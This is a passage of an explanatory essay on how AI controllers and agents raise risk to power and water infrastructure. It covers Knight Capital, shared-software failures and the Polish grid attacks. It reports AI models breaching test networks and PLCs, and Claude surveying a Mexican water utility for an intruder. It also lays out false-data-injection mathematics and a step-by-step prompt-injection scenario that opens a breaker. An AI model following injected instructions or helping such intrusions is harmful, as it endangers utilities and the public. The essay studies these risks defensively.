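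The first warnings came at about 8:01 on the morning of the launch. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and included the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending small orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. The router turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares in some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

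Knight's engineers then suspected the new code, which is often a sensible guess when a system fails on the day of an update. They made the problem worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working, because orders arriving at those servers now started Power Peg as well.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to the router, so the orders continued after the account passed it. A monitoring program showed staff the growing positions but not the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. At the average rate over the 45 minutes, Knight took on another $2 million of unwanted positions in less than a second. Only an automatic check could have enforced the limit at that speed. The SEC also criticised Knight for having no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

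The loss grew so large because the router was fast and had no enforced limit on its trading. A limit would have stopped it after a small loss, even at that speed. A clerk with the same unlimited authority would have needed far longer to place four million trades, and someone would probably have questioned them. In the SEC's words, speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

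Knight could have learned from an earlier accident. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk went on using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders. SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges over the 2012 failure.

Joseph Byrum's *When good A.I. goes bad* (INFORMS, 2018) uses the case to argue that giving AI more control leaves more room for error. The case supports a warning about control, but Knight's router followed fixed rules that people had written. Knight's engineers could read every line of the program and still chose the wrong remedy. A fault in a learned model might have been even harder to locate, although they could still have disconnected the router from the market.

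### Shared software: one flaw at many sites

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The failure grounded flights, disrupted hospitals and government offices, and took some financial companies offline, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026). These organisations had little in common except their security software. They had good reason to accept updates quickly, since a late update leaves known vulnerabilities open to attackers, but the same fast delivery spread the faulty update.

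When many units fail together because they share a fault, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A shared fault can make a disaster far more likely without changing the average number of failures. Suppose each of 100 power plants has a 1% chance of failing in any given year. The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a year, whether or not the plants share a flaw.

If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year is

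P(10 or more) = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*), summed from *k* = 10 to 100,

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* plants out of 100. The sum is about 0.000000076, or 1 in 13 million. Now suppose that the whole risk comes from a single shared flaw, which has a 1% chance each year of shutting down every plant at once. The chance of ten or more failures is then 1 in 100, or about 130,000 times higher.

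| | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a year | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |

The shared flaw also gives less warning. When faults are independent, some plant fails in most years, and the owners of the others can learn from it. The shared flaw causes no failures in 99 years out of 100, so even a long record without failures is weak evidence of safety.

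Real plants fall between these extremes, but even a small shared risk makes losing many plants at once much more likely. If a tenth of each plant's risk came from the shared flaw, the chance of losing all 100 together would be about 1 in 1,000. That is more than 10,000 times the chance of losing ten or more plants to independent faults.

Grids keep enough reserve to cover a few plant failures, not a hundred at once. If 100 plants each supplied 100 megawatts, losing them all would remove 10,000 megawatts, nearly three times continental Europe's primary reserve. Neighbours could not lend spare parts or repair crews, because they would need them too.

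### The attack on Polish energy sites

An attacker can also exploit a shared weakness. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers as well as generating power. The attacks came during snowstorms and low temperatures, and their only aim was destruction, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams. The report compares the attacks to arson.

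The US government alert *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that the attackers used default passwords, which manufacturers set at the factory and owners should replace, to reach operators' control screens and remote terminal units. These units pass readings and commands between a site and its control room. The alert adds that the problem is not limited to one manufacturer. Sites that run entirely different software can therefore share a vulnerability if their installers leave default passwords in place.

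The attackers disabled communications and remote control at multiple sites, but Poland's electricity generation and heat supply continued, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure*. Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency* reported that the attackers tried to destroy the data on the heat and power plant's devices, but security software blocked them. The same general kind of software caused the July 2024 failure.

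The result weakens any simple claim that attackers who take over many sites can turn off a country's power. A site that loses its remote connection can keep generating power, at least for a while, if its equipment can run on local controls. But its operators may be unable to adjust its output when the grid needs more or less power, which could matter a great deal if something else goes wrong that day.

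In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed a December 2025 attack on a second heat and power plant and described the whole campaign as considerably more complex than investigators had first believed. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers entered through a wind farm and moved from there to the plant over a private mobile network. Nobody had previously observed this route.

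The wind farm's equipment could affect only a small amount of electricity, but its network connection gave the attackers a way into a plant that also supplied heat. The town's water pump would pose the same danger if its controller shared a network with the chlorine equipment.

### What an AI controller would change

All four multipliers exist without AI, and AI would not strengthen them equally. It doesn't change the physics of a cascade, but a controller that saves money by using the grid more fully could use up the margin that prevents one. In the three-line example, an AI that finds cheap electricity outside the city might raise the flow from 180 to 240 megawatts. Every line would still be within its limit, but the city would lose power if one failed. Designers can forbid this by making N-1 security a fixed requirement, but the AI then needs accurate data about which lines are in service,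 which the regional coordinator lacked in 2003.

AI adds speed mainly where it replaces people. The larger change is in how much one system is allowed to control. Knight's router could do enormous damage, but only by trading shares. If an owner gives one AI system control of a dozen pumps, valves and generators, a single fault can reach all of them, even if the system is no faster than the separate controllers it replaced.

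Staff are also likely to become more dependent on AI if they lose their manual skills, as CISA warned. When FirstEnergy's computers stopped, several control-room charts went flat, though nobody appears to have acted on this clue. A fault in an AI adviser could be harder to notice because the adviser may go on producing plausible recommendations. A separate check on the raw readings would help, provided it did not depend on the same faulty data.

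AI could add the most risk through shared software. Training a leading model is expensive, so many companies may use models from the same few suppliers. If a supplier updates a model that it hosts, every system built on that model could behave differently on the same day. Identical models may also make the same mistake under the same conditions, which the Bank of England feared could happen at trading firms.

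For now, this is more a forecast than a description of the grid. Swissgrid's Optimizer and the controller at the Japanese chemical plant do different jobs, and neither owner has said that they share a model. Today, shared flaws that can disable such systems are more likely to be in the operating systems, networks and security software around them. Exposure to shared flaws will grow if utilities start to build their controllers on the same few general-purpose models. A supplier's bad update could then reach grids that are not connected by power lines.

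## Why does a rare flaw stop being rare once someone looks for it?

The bug in GE's alarm program stayed hidden for more than three million hours of operation because triggering it took a rare coincidence that nobody was trying to arrange. Low odds of hitting a flaw in ordinary use don't mean that someone looking for it is unlikely to find it.

### One input in a trillion

Suppose one input in a trillion triggers a flaw in a controller that receives a million inputs a day. By chance, that input would turn up on average once in a million days, or about 2,700 years. The chance of it appearing in any given ten years is about 0.4%. An owner who worried only about accidents might therefore reasonably leave the flaw alone, but an attacker who knows the input can send it today.

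The attacker first has to find the flaw. Random guessing would take about a trillion tries, but the attacker can make them on a private copy of the software, where they set off no alarms. A thousand computers that each made 10,000 tries a second would need about 28 hours on average. Reading the code can be much quicker. Suppose the flaw appears only when a 40-digit binary number in a message has one particular value. There are 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, but a programmer who spots the line that tests for the right one can copy the value from the code.

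How often a flaw occurs in normal use has little effect on *p*, the chance that someone finds and uses it. That chance depends on how much effort the search takes, what the attacker stands to gain and whether the input can reach the real controller. If the town's PLC accepts readings only from a sensor wired directly to it, someone on the office network who knows the bad input still can't send it.

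### How much can testing show?

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli pointed out that software does not wear out the way a bearing does. They treated a program as either right or wrong for a given input and internal state. Its failures look random only because its inputs vary.

If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λ*n*). A tester who has seen no failures can ask how high λ could be before such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

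e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 hours without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the program fails less than once in 1,000 hours. By the same rule, three million hours without a failure imply that GE's alarm program fails less than once in a million hours. A hundred control rooms running it would together reach a million hours in less than 14 months.

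Critical systems often need far lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They do not think this is excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system and still 34 years for ten thousand copies running in parallel.

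Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system takes one input a day, and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target falls from more than a million years to about 16 months. But slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and the tester also has to know which answers are right. Checking answers would be a serious problem for an AI that schedules a power grid, because there may be no agreed correct schedule to compare with its own.

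Finding and fixing bugs during testing helps less and less as testing goes on. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Programmers find and remove the common faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

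Those leftover faults seldom trouble an ordinary user, but an attacker can use any that are exploitable. The 3/*n* rule also holds only if future inputs resemble the test inputs. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, but an attacker deliberately sends inputs that are not. Even a controller that had passed 340,000 years of realistic tests could fail on the first hostile message. Only a mathematical proof could cover every possible input.

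### Project Glasswing

For a long time, rare flaws were partly protected because few people had the skill to find them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) was meant to prepare for the loss of that protection. That April, the AI company gave Microsoft, Google, the Linux Foundation and other organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did.

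The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to process video, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw, because only unusual data triggers it. Anthropic attributes the model's success to its ability to read code and reason about it. Reading the code is the same shortcut as copying down the 40-digit number.

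By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its model estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found there were serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% to be real vulnerabilities and 62.4% to be serious.

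Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the open-source code, who had patched only 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected more fixes soon, because the usual 90-day period for repairs had only recently begun.

The backlog was still there after that period ended. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed the records after almost five months. Out of 26,153 findings, Anthropic had entered 2,736 in its public ledger and marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, which is still less than 2% of the findings. The ledger also suggests that the model overrates the severity of flaws. It rated 91.5% of one set as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the numbers are Anthropic's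 own.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds too much detail. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right about the other models, Anthropic's result is less impressive but more worrying, since attackers could already have had equally good tools.

Finding a flaw is only part of a break-in. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test that measured the cost of a complete break-in. AISI built a well-defended office network for a fictional company, with no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of the network's research systems in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed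 every time.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so a real break-in could well cost more. But even at 100 times the price, it would be less than $17,000, which many criminal groups could afford.

More computing power also helps. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attacked a simulated office network and a simulated industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in computing power improved their performance by roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no levelling off.

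### From a network to a machine

An intruder who can send commands to a plant may still not know which ones would do damage. Kaspersky researchers cited in Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) say this lack of knowledge has kept physical sabotage rare. The attackers' own software also has bugs. A coding error made one piece of malware aimed at Israeli water plants delete itself before it reached its destructive stage.

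In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could work out the missing knowledge themselves. They connected four real PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to four simulated processes involving tanks and heaters. Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and some live readings. It was not told how to communicate with the PLC or which values in its memory controlled what.

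An agent could take up to 100 actions in an hour, and it succeeded only if it held the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds. Five models tried every combination of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

| How far the agent got | Runs |
|---|---|
| Never obtained valid data from the PLC | 98 |
| Read data but changed nothing that affected the process | 5 |
| Changed a relevant value but did not sustain the harmful state | 62 |
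| Sustained the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, and the other four models succeeded between 5 and 15 times each, for a total of 75 successes. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with all 16 combinations, but three times out of three with only nine. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, though repeated attempts give staff more chances to notice. A failed attempt can also do harm. Unexpected traffic can interrupt sensitive industrial equipment, according to Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026).

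Unfamiliar communication methods stopped the most runs. Agents could read data from the Siemens and Schneider controllers in nearly every run, but from the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers in only 12 of 60 runs each. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the four controllers with a software version that used one common protocol, agents got as far as changing a relevant value in all 60 runs. An unusual protocol therefore delays attackers, but the delay will probably shrink as models improve.

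The other obstacle was the process itself, because the control program kept working against the agent. In 90 matched pairs of runs, giving agents more detailed readings raised the number of successes from 38 to 57. Plants collect such readings to help operators run the process well, and an intruder who can see them gets the same help.

Zhou and colleagues had set up the PLCs to accept changes, so 141 of the 142 runs that read data from a PLC also got it to accept a change. The agents didn't need to discover a new coding mistake, but they did have to find a combination of permitted commands that would cause harm. Operators in a real plant might never send that combination by accident.

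PLCBench did not test whether agents could break in, since every agent started with network access to the PLC. The processes were simulated, and no operators were there to respond. The models tested are no longer the best available. GPT-6.2 Astra might well succeed more often, though alert operators would probably stop some attacks.

### The Booz Allen and Frenos studies

A study by Booz Allen Hamilton, an American technology and defence contractor, included the break-in. It came out on 6 October 2026, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. In an isolated laboratory, the company built an imitation factory with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. It told AI models the network's boundaries but gave them no engineering documents.

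Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight of Booz Allen's goals. In one run, a model began acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer defences. In another test, a model found a robotic arm and moved it. The models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own commands. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but the work used to take several specialists and days of effort. Network barriers and security software slowed the models down, and a local setting once stopped one from starting a motor.

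The models did not act alone, since people approved every exploit and every physical action. Booz Allen chose the goals and the equipment, did not name the models, and called the findings preliminary. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues that only independent replication could show how widely the results apply.

Frenos, a security company, tested only whether AI models could plan attacks. According to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, Frenos told ten models about a target, the attacker's existing access, the available actions and the goal, then tested each plan in a simulation. Three leading commercial models succeeded in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, but three others managed only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best open-weight model, a kind that anyone can download and run, reached 36.2%. The open-weight result may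 matter more in the long run, because no company can cut off an attacker's access to a model they have already downloaded.

The headline figure of 90% is easy to misread. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos ran 16,980 tests, of which 13,884 concerned single decisions and only 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan. The models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos said the study did not show that AI could choose a target and attack it without human direction.

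Booz Allen and Frenos both profit when plant owners worry about AI attackers. Booz Allen sells a product that lures these attackers toward decoys, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. Frenos sells simulated attacks on industrial networks and offers a free "Mythos Readiness Assessment" to attract customers (Frenos, 2026). Their results may still be correct, but PLCBench is stronger evidence because its university researchers named the models they used and published their scoring rules.

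### A failed attempt in Mexico

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. One victim was the water utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the intruder got into the utility's office network in January and used Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that connected the offices to the industrial equipment and identified it as a valuable target, although the intruder had shown no earlier interest in such equipment.

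Claude then studied the supplier's documentation and tried a long list of passwords. None worked, and Dragos, which sells security for industrial networks, found no evidence that the intruder reached the operational controls. Dragos concluded that the AI had contributed no new way of attacking industrial equipment. It helped by noticing the equipment within hours, which would have taken an intruder working by hand considerably longer.

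AI brought the search as far as the utility, where an ordinary password stopped it. The Polish wind and solar farms had default passwords, and the attackers got in without any reported help from AI.

Later attacks did more damage, disrupting utilities in at least seven states over about six months and causing flooding and loss of pressure. On 19 August 2026 CISA warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against a type of device common in water systems, power generation and chemical plants, according to the Center for AI Safety. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that the same type of device had played a key role in a series of attacks on American water systems. But Help Net Security noted in October that nobody had publicly attributed the utility disruptions to AI. The code may have saved the attackers time without giving them an ability they lacked.

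### Why slow repairs decide who benefits

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. They can search their own code before they release it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Plant owners can also rehearse attacks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, which saved them a great deal of time.

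A fix only helps once it is running in the plant. If both sides start searching for a flaw at the same time, then:

time exposed = defender's search time + repair time − attacker's search time

A negative result means the defender installed the fix before the attacker found the flaw. Suppose a supplier finds a flaw in a month and a plant takes another 12 months to install the fix. If the attacker needs two years to find the same flaw, the plant is safe with 11 months to spare. If AI cuts the attacker's search to a month, the plant is exposed for 12 months. A three-month head start for the defender would reduce that to nine months. The same head start would fully protect a browser that updates itself within two weeks.

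Finding flaws faster can make browsers safer and power plants less safe, because power plants take longer to patch. According to the trade magazine POWER, patching a substation or power station often requires a planned outage, work with the supplier and regulatory approval, which can delay the patch for months or years. AI can help write the patch but can't bring forward the outage needed to install it.

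A published fix can even increase the danger for owners who can't install it right away. Attackers can compare the old software with the new to see what changed, instead of searching the whole program. They can also reuse what they learn. Cybersecurity Dive reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a flaw catalogued in 2021 from one PLC to another device. The researchers said significant hurdles remain before AI could carry out such an attack without human guidance.

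Some equipment will never get a fix. Leo Simonovich, an executive at the power-industry supplier Siemens Energy, expects many suppliers to secure their current products and stop supporting older ones. In POWER, he advised owners to prepare for a glut of unsupported software and to limit the damage with firewalls and divided networks. In August OpenAI and Anthropic backed an open letter asking AI companies to give defenders access to their best models, along with money and training, during major incidents. But Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) noted that the signatories set no deadlines and promised no specific sums.

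Plant owners also have a sound reason to be slow to patch. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix could make a program less reliable by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long run without failures. Patching a controller that has run for ten years therefore discards some of the evidence that it is reliable. An owner worried about accidents should leave well-tested software alone, but the threat of attack is a reason to patch as soon as possible, and waiting becomes riskier as flaws become easier to find.

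## How can an attacker take over an AI controller?

An attacker can take over an AI controller even if its owner installs every patch on time, because some attacks don't require a coding mistake. The attacker can break into the computer that runs the AI, feed the AI false readings, hide instructions in text it processes, or corrupt the model before it is installed, for example by tampering with its training data. Break-ins and false readings are older than AI, but AI changes how much an attacker can achieve with them. Hidden instructions and corrupted training data work only because the controller is a learned model.

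### The computer under the AI

An AI controller runs on an ordinary computer with an operating system, passwords and network connections. If the town buys a model to schedule its water pump, a server runs the model and sends start and stop commands to the PLC. An intruder who takes over that server can switch the model off and send other commands without knowing anything about machine learning. The PLC accepts these commands because they come from the right account.

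An attacker can get into an AI controller through familiar weaknesses. In *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) list outdated systems, unpatched firmware, weak authentication and devices that still have their factory passwords. They add that many industrial control networks date from a time when designers expected them to stay isolated.

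AI makes such a break-in more valuable, because an intruder who takes over one server can operate every pump and valve that the AI controls. The server also needs more connections than a PLC with a two-metre rule. It may receive electricity prices, weather forecasts and updates from its supplier, and each connection is another possible way in.

Staff may also take longer to notice an attack. An operator who knows that the pump starts at two metres will wonder why it is running at four. But if a model schedules the pump around electricity prices, a run at an odd hour looks normal.

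The intruder still gets only the permissions the AI had. In Google's data centres, the local control system checked every instruction from the AI against its own limits, and it would have checked an intruder's instructions the same way.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, set this route aside and test a grid-control AI only against false inputs, because they reason that operators keep their models in secure computer systems and hold equipment networks to high security standards. That is a fair way to narrow an experiment, but some operators fall short of those standards. The attackers in Poland got into wind and solar farms with default passwords.

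### False readings

An attacker who cannot reach the controller may still reach its sensors, or the network that carries their readings. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 after it damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. It used previously unknown flaws to manipulate the PLCs that ran the centrifuges. During the attack, it replayed readings it had recorded in normal operation, so the monitoring screens showed healthy machines.

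Replaying old readings is harder on a power grid, because many meters measure related things and the control room compares them. If two meters on the same line disagree, at least one is wrong. Grid operators do this comparison with a calculation called state estimation, which finds the condition of the grid that best fits all the readings. In its simplified form, the calculation assumes

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

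Here *x* is the list of unknown quantities, *z* is the list of meter readings, and *e* is the list of measurement errors. *H* is a table of numbers, fixed by the layout and electrical properties of the grid, that gives the reading each meter should show for any *x*. The best estimate, *x̂*, is

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

where *W* gives more weight to more accurate meters. The software then works out what the meters should have read if *x̂* were true and measures the mismatch, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖. If the mismatch exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data.

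Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can pass this check. The attacker picks any error *c* to introduce into the estimate and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The new estimate is

(*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*

and the new mismatch is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The estimate has moved by *c*, but the mismatch has not changed. If the real readings would have passed the check, the false ones pass too. The false readings are consistent with one another because together they describe a state the grid could be in.

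For example, suppose two identical lines run from a power station to a city, and each carries *x* megawatts. Meter A measures one line, meter B measures the other, and meter C measures the total, 2*x*. If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate of *x* is (A + B + 2C)/6. The software reports bad data if the mismatch exceeds 5.

| | A | B | C | Estimated flow per line | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
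| Honest readings | 98 | 100 | 201 | 100 MW | 2.2 |
| Attacker lowers A by 30 | 68 | 100 | 201 | 95 MW | 29.6 |
| Attacker lowers A and B by 30 and C by 60 | 68 | 70 | 141 | 70 MW | 2.2 |

Changing one meter moves the estimate by only 5 megawatts and sets off the alarm, but changing all three in proportion moves it by 30 without setting off the alarm. If each line can safely carry 100 megawatts, a controller that relies on the estimate may send another 30 down each one. Each line would then carry 130 megawatts while the screen showed 100.

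This attacker had to alter every meter, but on a large grid most meter readings don't depend on a given unknown quantity. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually introduce a chosen error into a chosen quantity by altering only ten meters.

The owner can defend against this attack by guarding meter C so well that nobody can alter it. The attacker's change to C, which is 2*c*, must then be zero, so *c* must also be zero. The attacker can then only hide small errors within the mismatch that the software tolerates, which in this example shifts the estimate by at most about 2 megawatts. A grid with hundreds of unknown quantities needs at least as many guarded measurements to get the same protection.

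Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) describe other practical limits on the attack in a longer journal version of the paper. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes often as crews take equipment out for maintenance. Normally only the control centre has that information. Many meters are inside guarded substations. The simplified equations also become less accurate on large grids, so false readings based on them may have less effect there.

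Finally, Liu and colleagues point out that control-room staff usually take part in decisions and that experienced operators may notice something odd. A closed-loop AI would remove that protection, at least for the decisions it makes alone.

### How small changes mislead a learned controller

The pump's PLC has one obvious weak point, its written threshold of two metres. An attacker has to push the reading below that level to start the motor. A learned controller has no written threshold. Its response depends on thousands or millions of numbers set during training, and a modest change to several readings at once can cause a bad decision that nobody anticipated.

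*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) tested this on a simulated local grid with 20 solar installations. A controller trained by reinforcement learning set the inverters, batteries and other equipment once an hour to keep voltages within 5% of normal. The attacker knew exactly how the controller worked and could change each voltage reading by up to 10% of the normal voltage. For each set of readings, the attacker calculated which small changes would push the controller toward the action it rated worst, applied them, and repeated the calculation 20 times.

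The controller allowed 650 voltage violations in 50 simulated days without an attack and 5,437 under a refined attack. A cruder attack that calculated the changes only once caused 3,000. The refined attack did more harm because it aimed its changes more carefully, even though it pushed only 44% of the altered readings to the maximum, compared with 92% for the cruder attack.

Chung and Zhang then trained new controllers on falsified readings. A controller trained against the refined attack had no violations under either attack. A controller trained only against the cruder attack still had 257 violations under the refined attack, so the defence worked best against attacks the designers had prepared for.

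The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in some ways. Few attackers would know a controller completely. A 10% change is also twice the deviation allowed on the grid, so it could make a normal voltage look like an emergency, and a conventional controller might react badly to that too. The undefended controller was not very good even without an attack, averaging about one violation every two hours.

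Tjhay and colleagues gave their attacker less knowledge. They tested an AI that reroutes power around overloaded lines on a small simulated grid. Random sensor faults reduced its performance by less than 10% in most tests, as did a calculated attack that changed readings by up to 10%. But an attacker that had learned by trial and error when and where to strike cut the grid's survival time to less than 30% of normal, while changing only about 53 of every 1,000 decisions. However, this attacker could also replace readings with zeros or enormous numbers, which a simple plausibility check might catch.

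The grid's own error check makes the attack harder. Changes that fool the AI will not usually have the form *Hc*, so they increase the mismatch. According to the *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), the mismatch set off the conventional alarm and kept attacks on an AI that looks for false grid data from succeeding often. That AI was a detector, not a controller, but a controller that reads checked data should get some of the same protection.

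Designers can also have an AI give up control when conditions look unfamiliar. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, proposes a controller that estimates its own uncertainty and hands over to a conventional optimiser in such conditions. That should help most against crude falsification, because false readings of the form *Hc* may look like an ordinary day's and so not trigger the handover.

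### Why language models follow the wrong instructions

Attackers can mislead a language-model agent with words as well as numbers. *Prompt injection* means putting text in a language model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker can put this text in something the agent will read, such as an email, a maintenance log or a supplier's manual, without access to the agent's computer or sensors.

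Older software had a similar problem with databases. A website might insert a customer's form entry directly into a database command. A customer who typed a fragment of a command instead of a name could then make the database run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the customer's text separately. The database interprets the command first, so it treats whatever the customer typed as a name.

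David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* why this remedy does not carry over to language models. A language model receives one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. That sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's question and the outsider's document. Developers can label the document as data and train the model to respect the label, but the label is just more text that influences the prediction. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse".

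Suppose a utility uses an agent to prepare for line repairs. It reads work orders from contractors, looks up the equipment and can operate circuit breakers, the switches that disconnect lines. An attacker who has taken over a contractor's email account could proceed like this:

1. The attacker submits a normal work order for line 12, with a note claiming that the breaker on line 7 must also be open during the repair.
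2. The utility's software combines the agent's instructions, the grid data and the work order into one text.
3. The model treats the note as part of its task and writes a plan that opens both breakers.
4. Another program turns the plan into commands in the format that the control system expects.
5. The control system receives a valid command from an authorised account and opens the breaker on line 7.

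Every program here does what its programmers intended. The control system cannot reject the command as a forgery, because the agent did send it.

What happens next depends on the agent's authority. If the agent can only advise, an operator may ask why a repair on line 12 requires taking line 7 out of service, although a busy operator might accept a plausible safety reason. If it can act on its own, it may open the breaker before anyone asks. California's Genie only advises, so a misleading request to it could at worst lead a reviewer to make a bad decision.

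### From a notice to a robot's arm

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested how well text injection works against a language model that controls machines. In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, directed up to three robots doing chores such as putting food in the fridge. The attacker wanted the robots either to break a mug and an egg, or to put a knife in the microwave and close the door, which takes four steps in the right order.

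The attacker could alter the task instruction, as if someone had tampered with the robots' job queue, or add to the list of things a robot observed, as if its camera had read a notice on the kitchen wall. Nagaraja and colleagues inserted the notice directly as text. A real robot would have to read it through an imperfect camera, so it would probably follow the notice less often.

They made 80 attacks on a single robot, using several styles of wording:

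| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The robot did at least part of the harm and failed its chore | 44 |
| The robot did at least part of the harm and finished its chore | 10 |
| The robot only finished its chore | 6 |
| The robot did neither | 20 |

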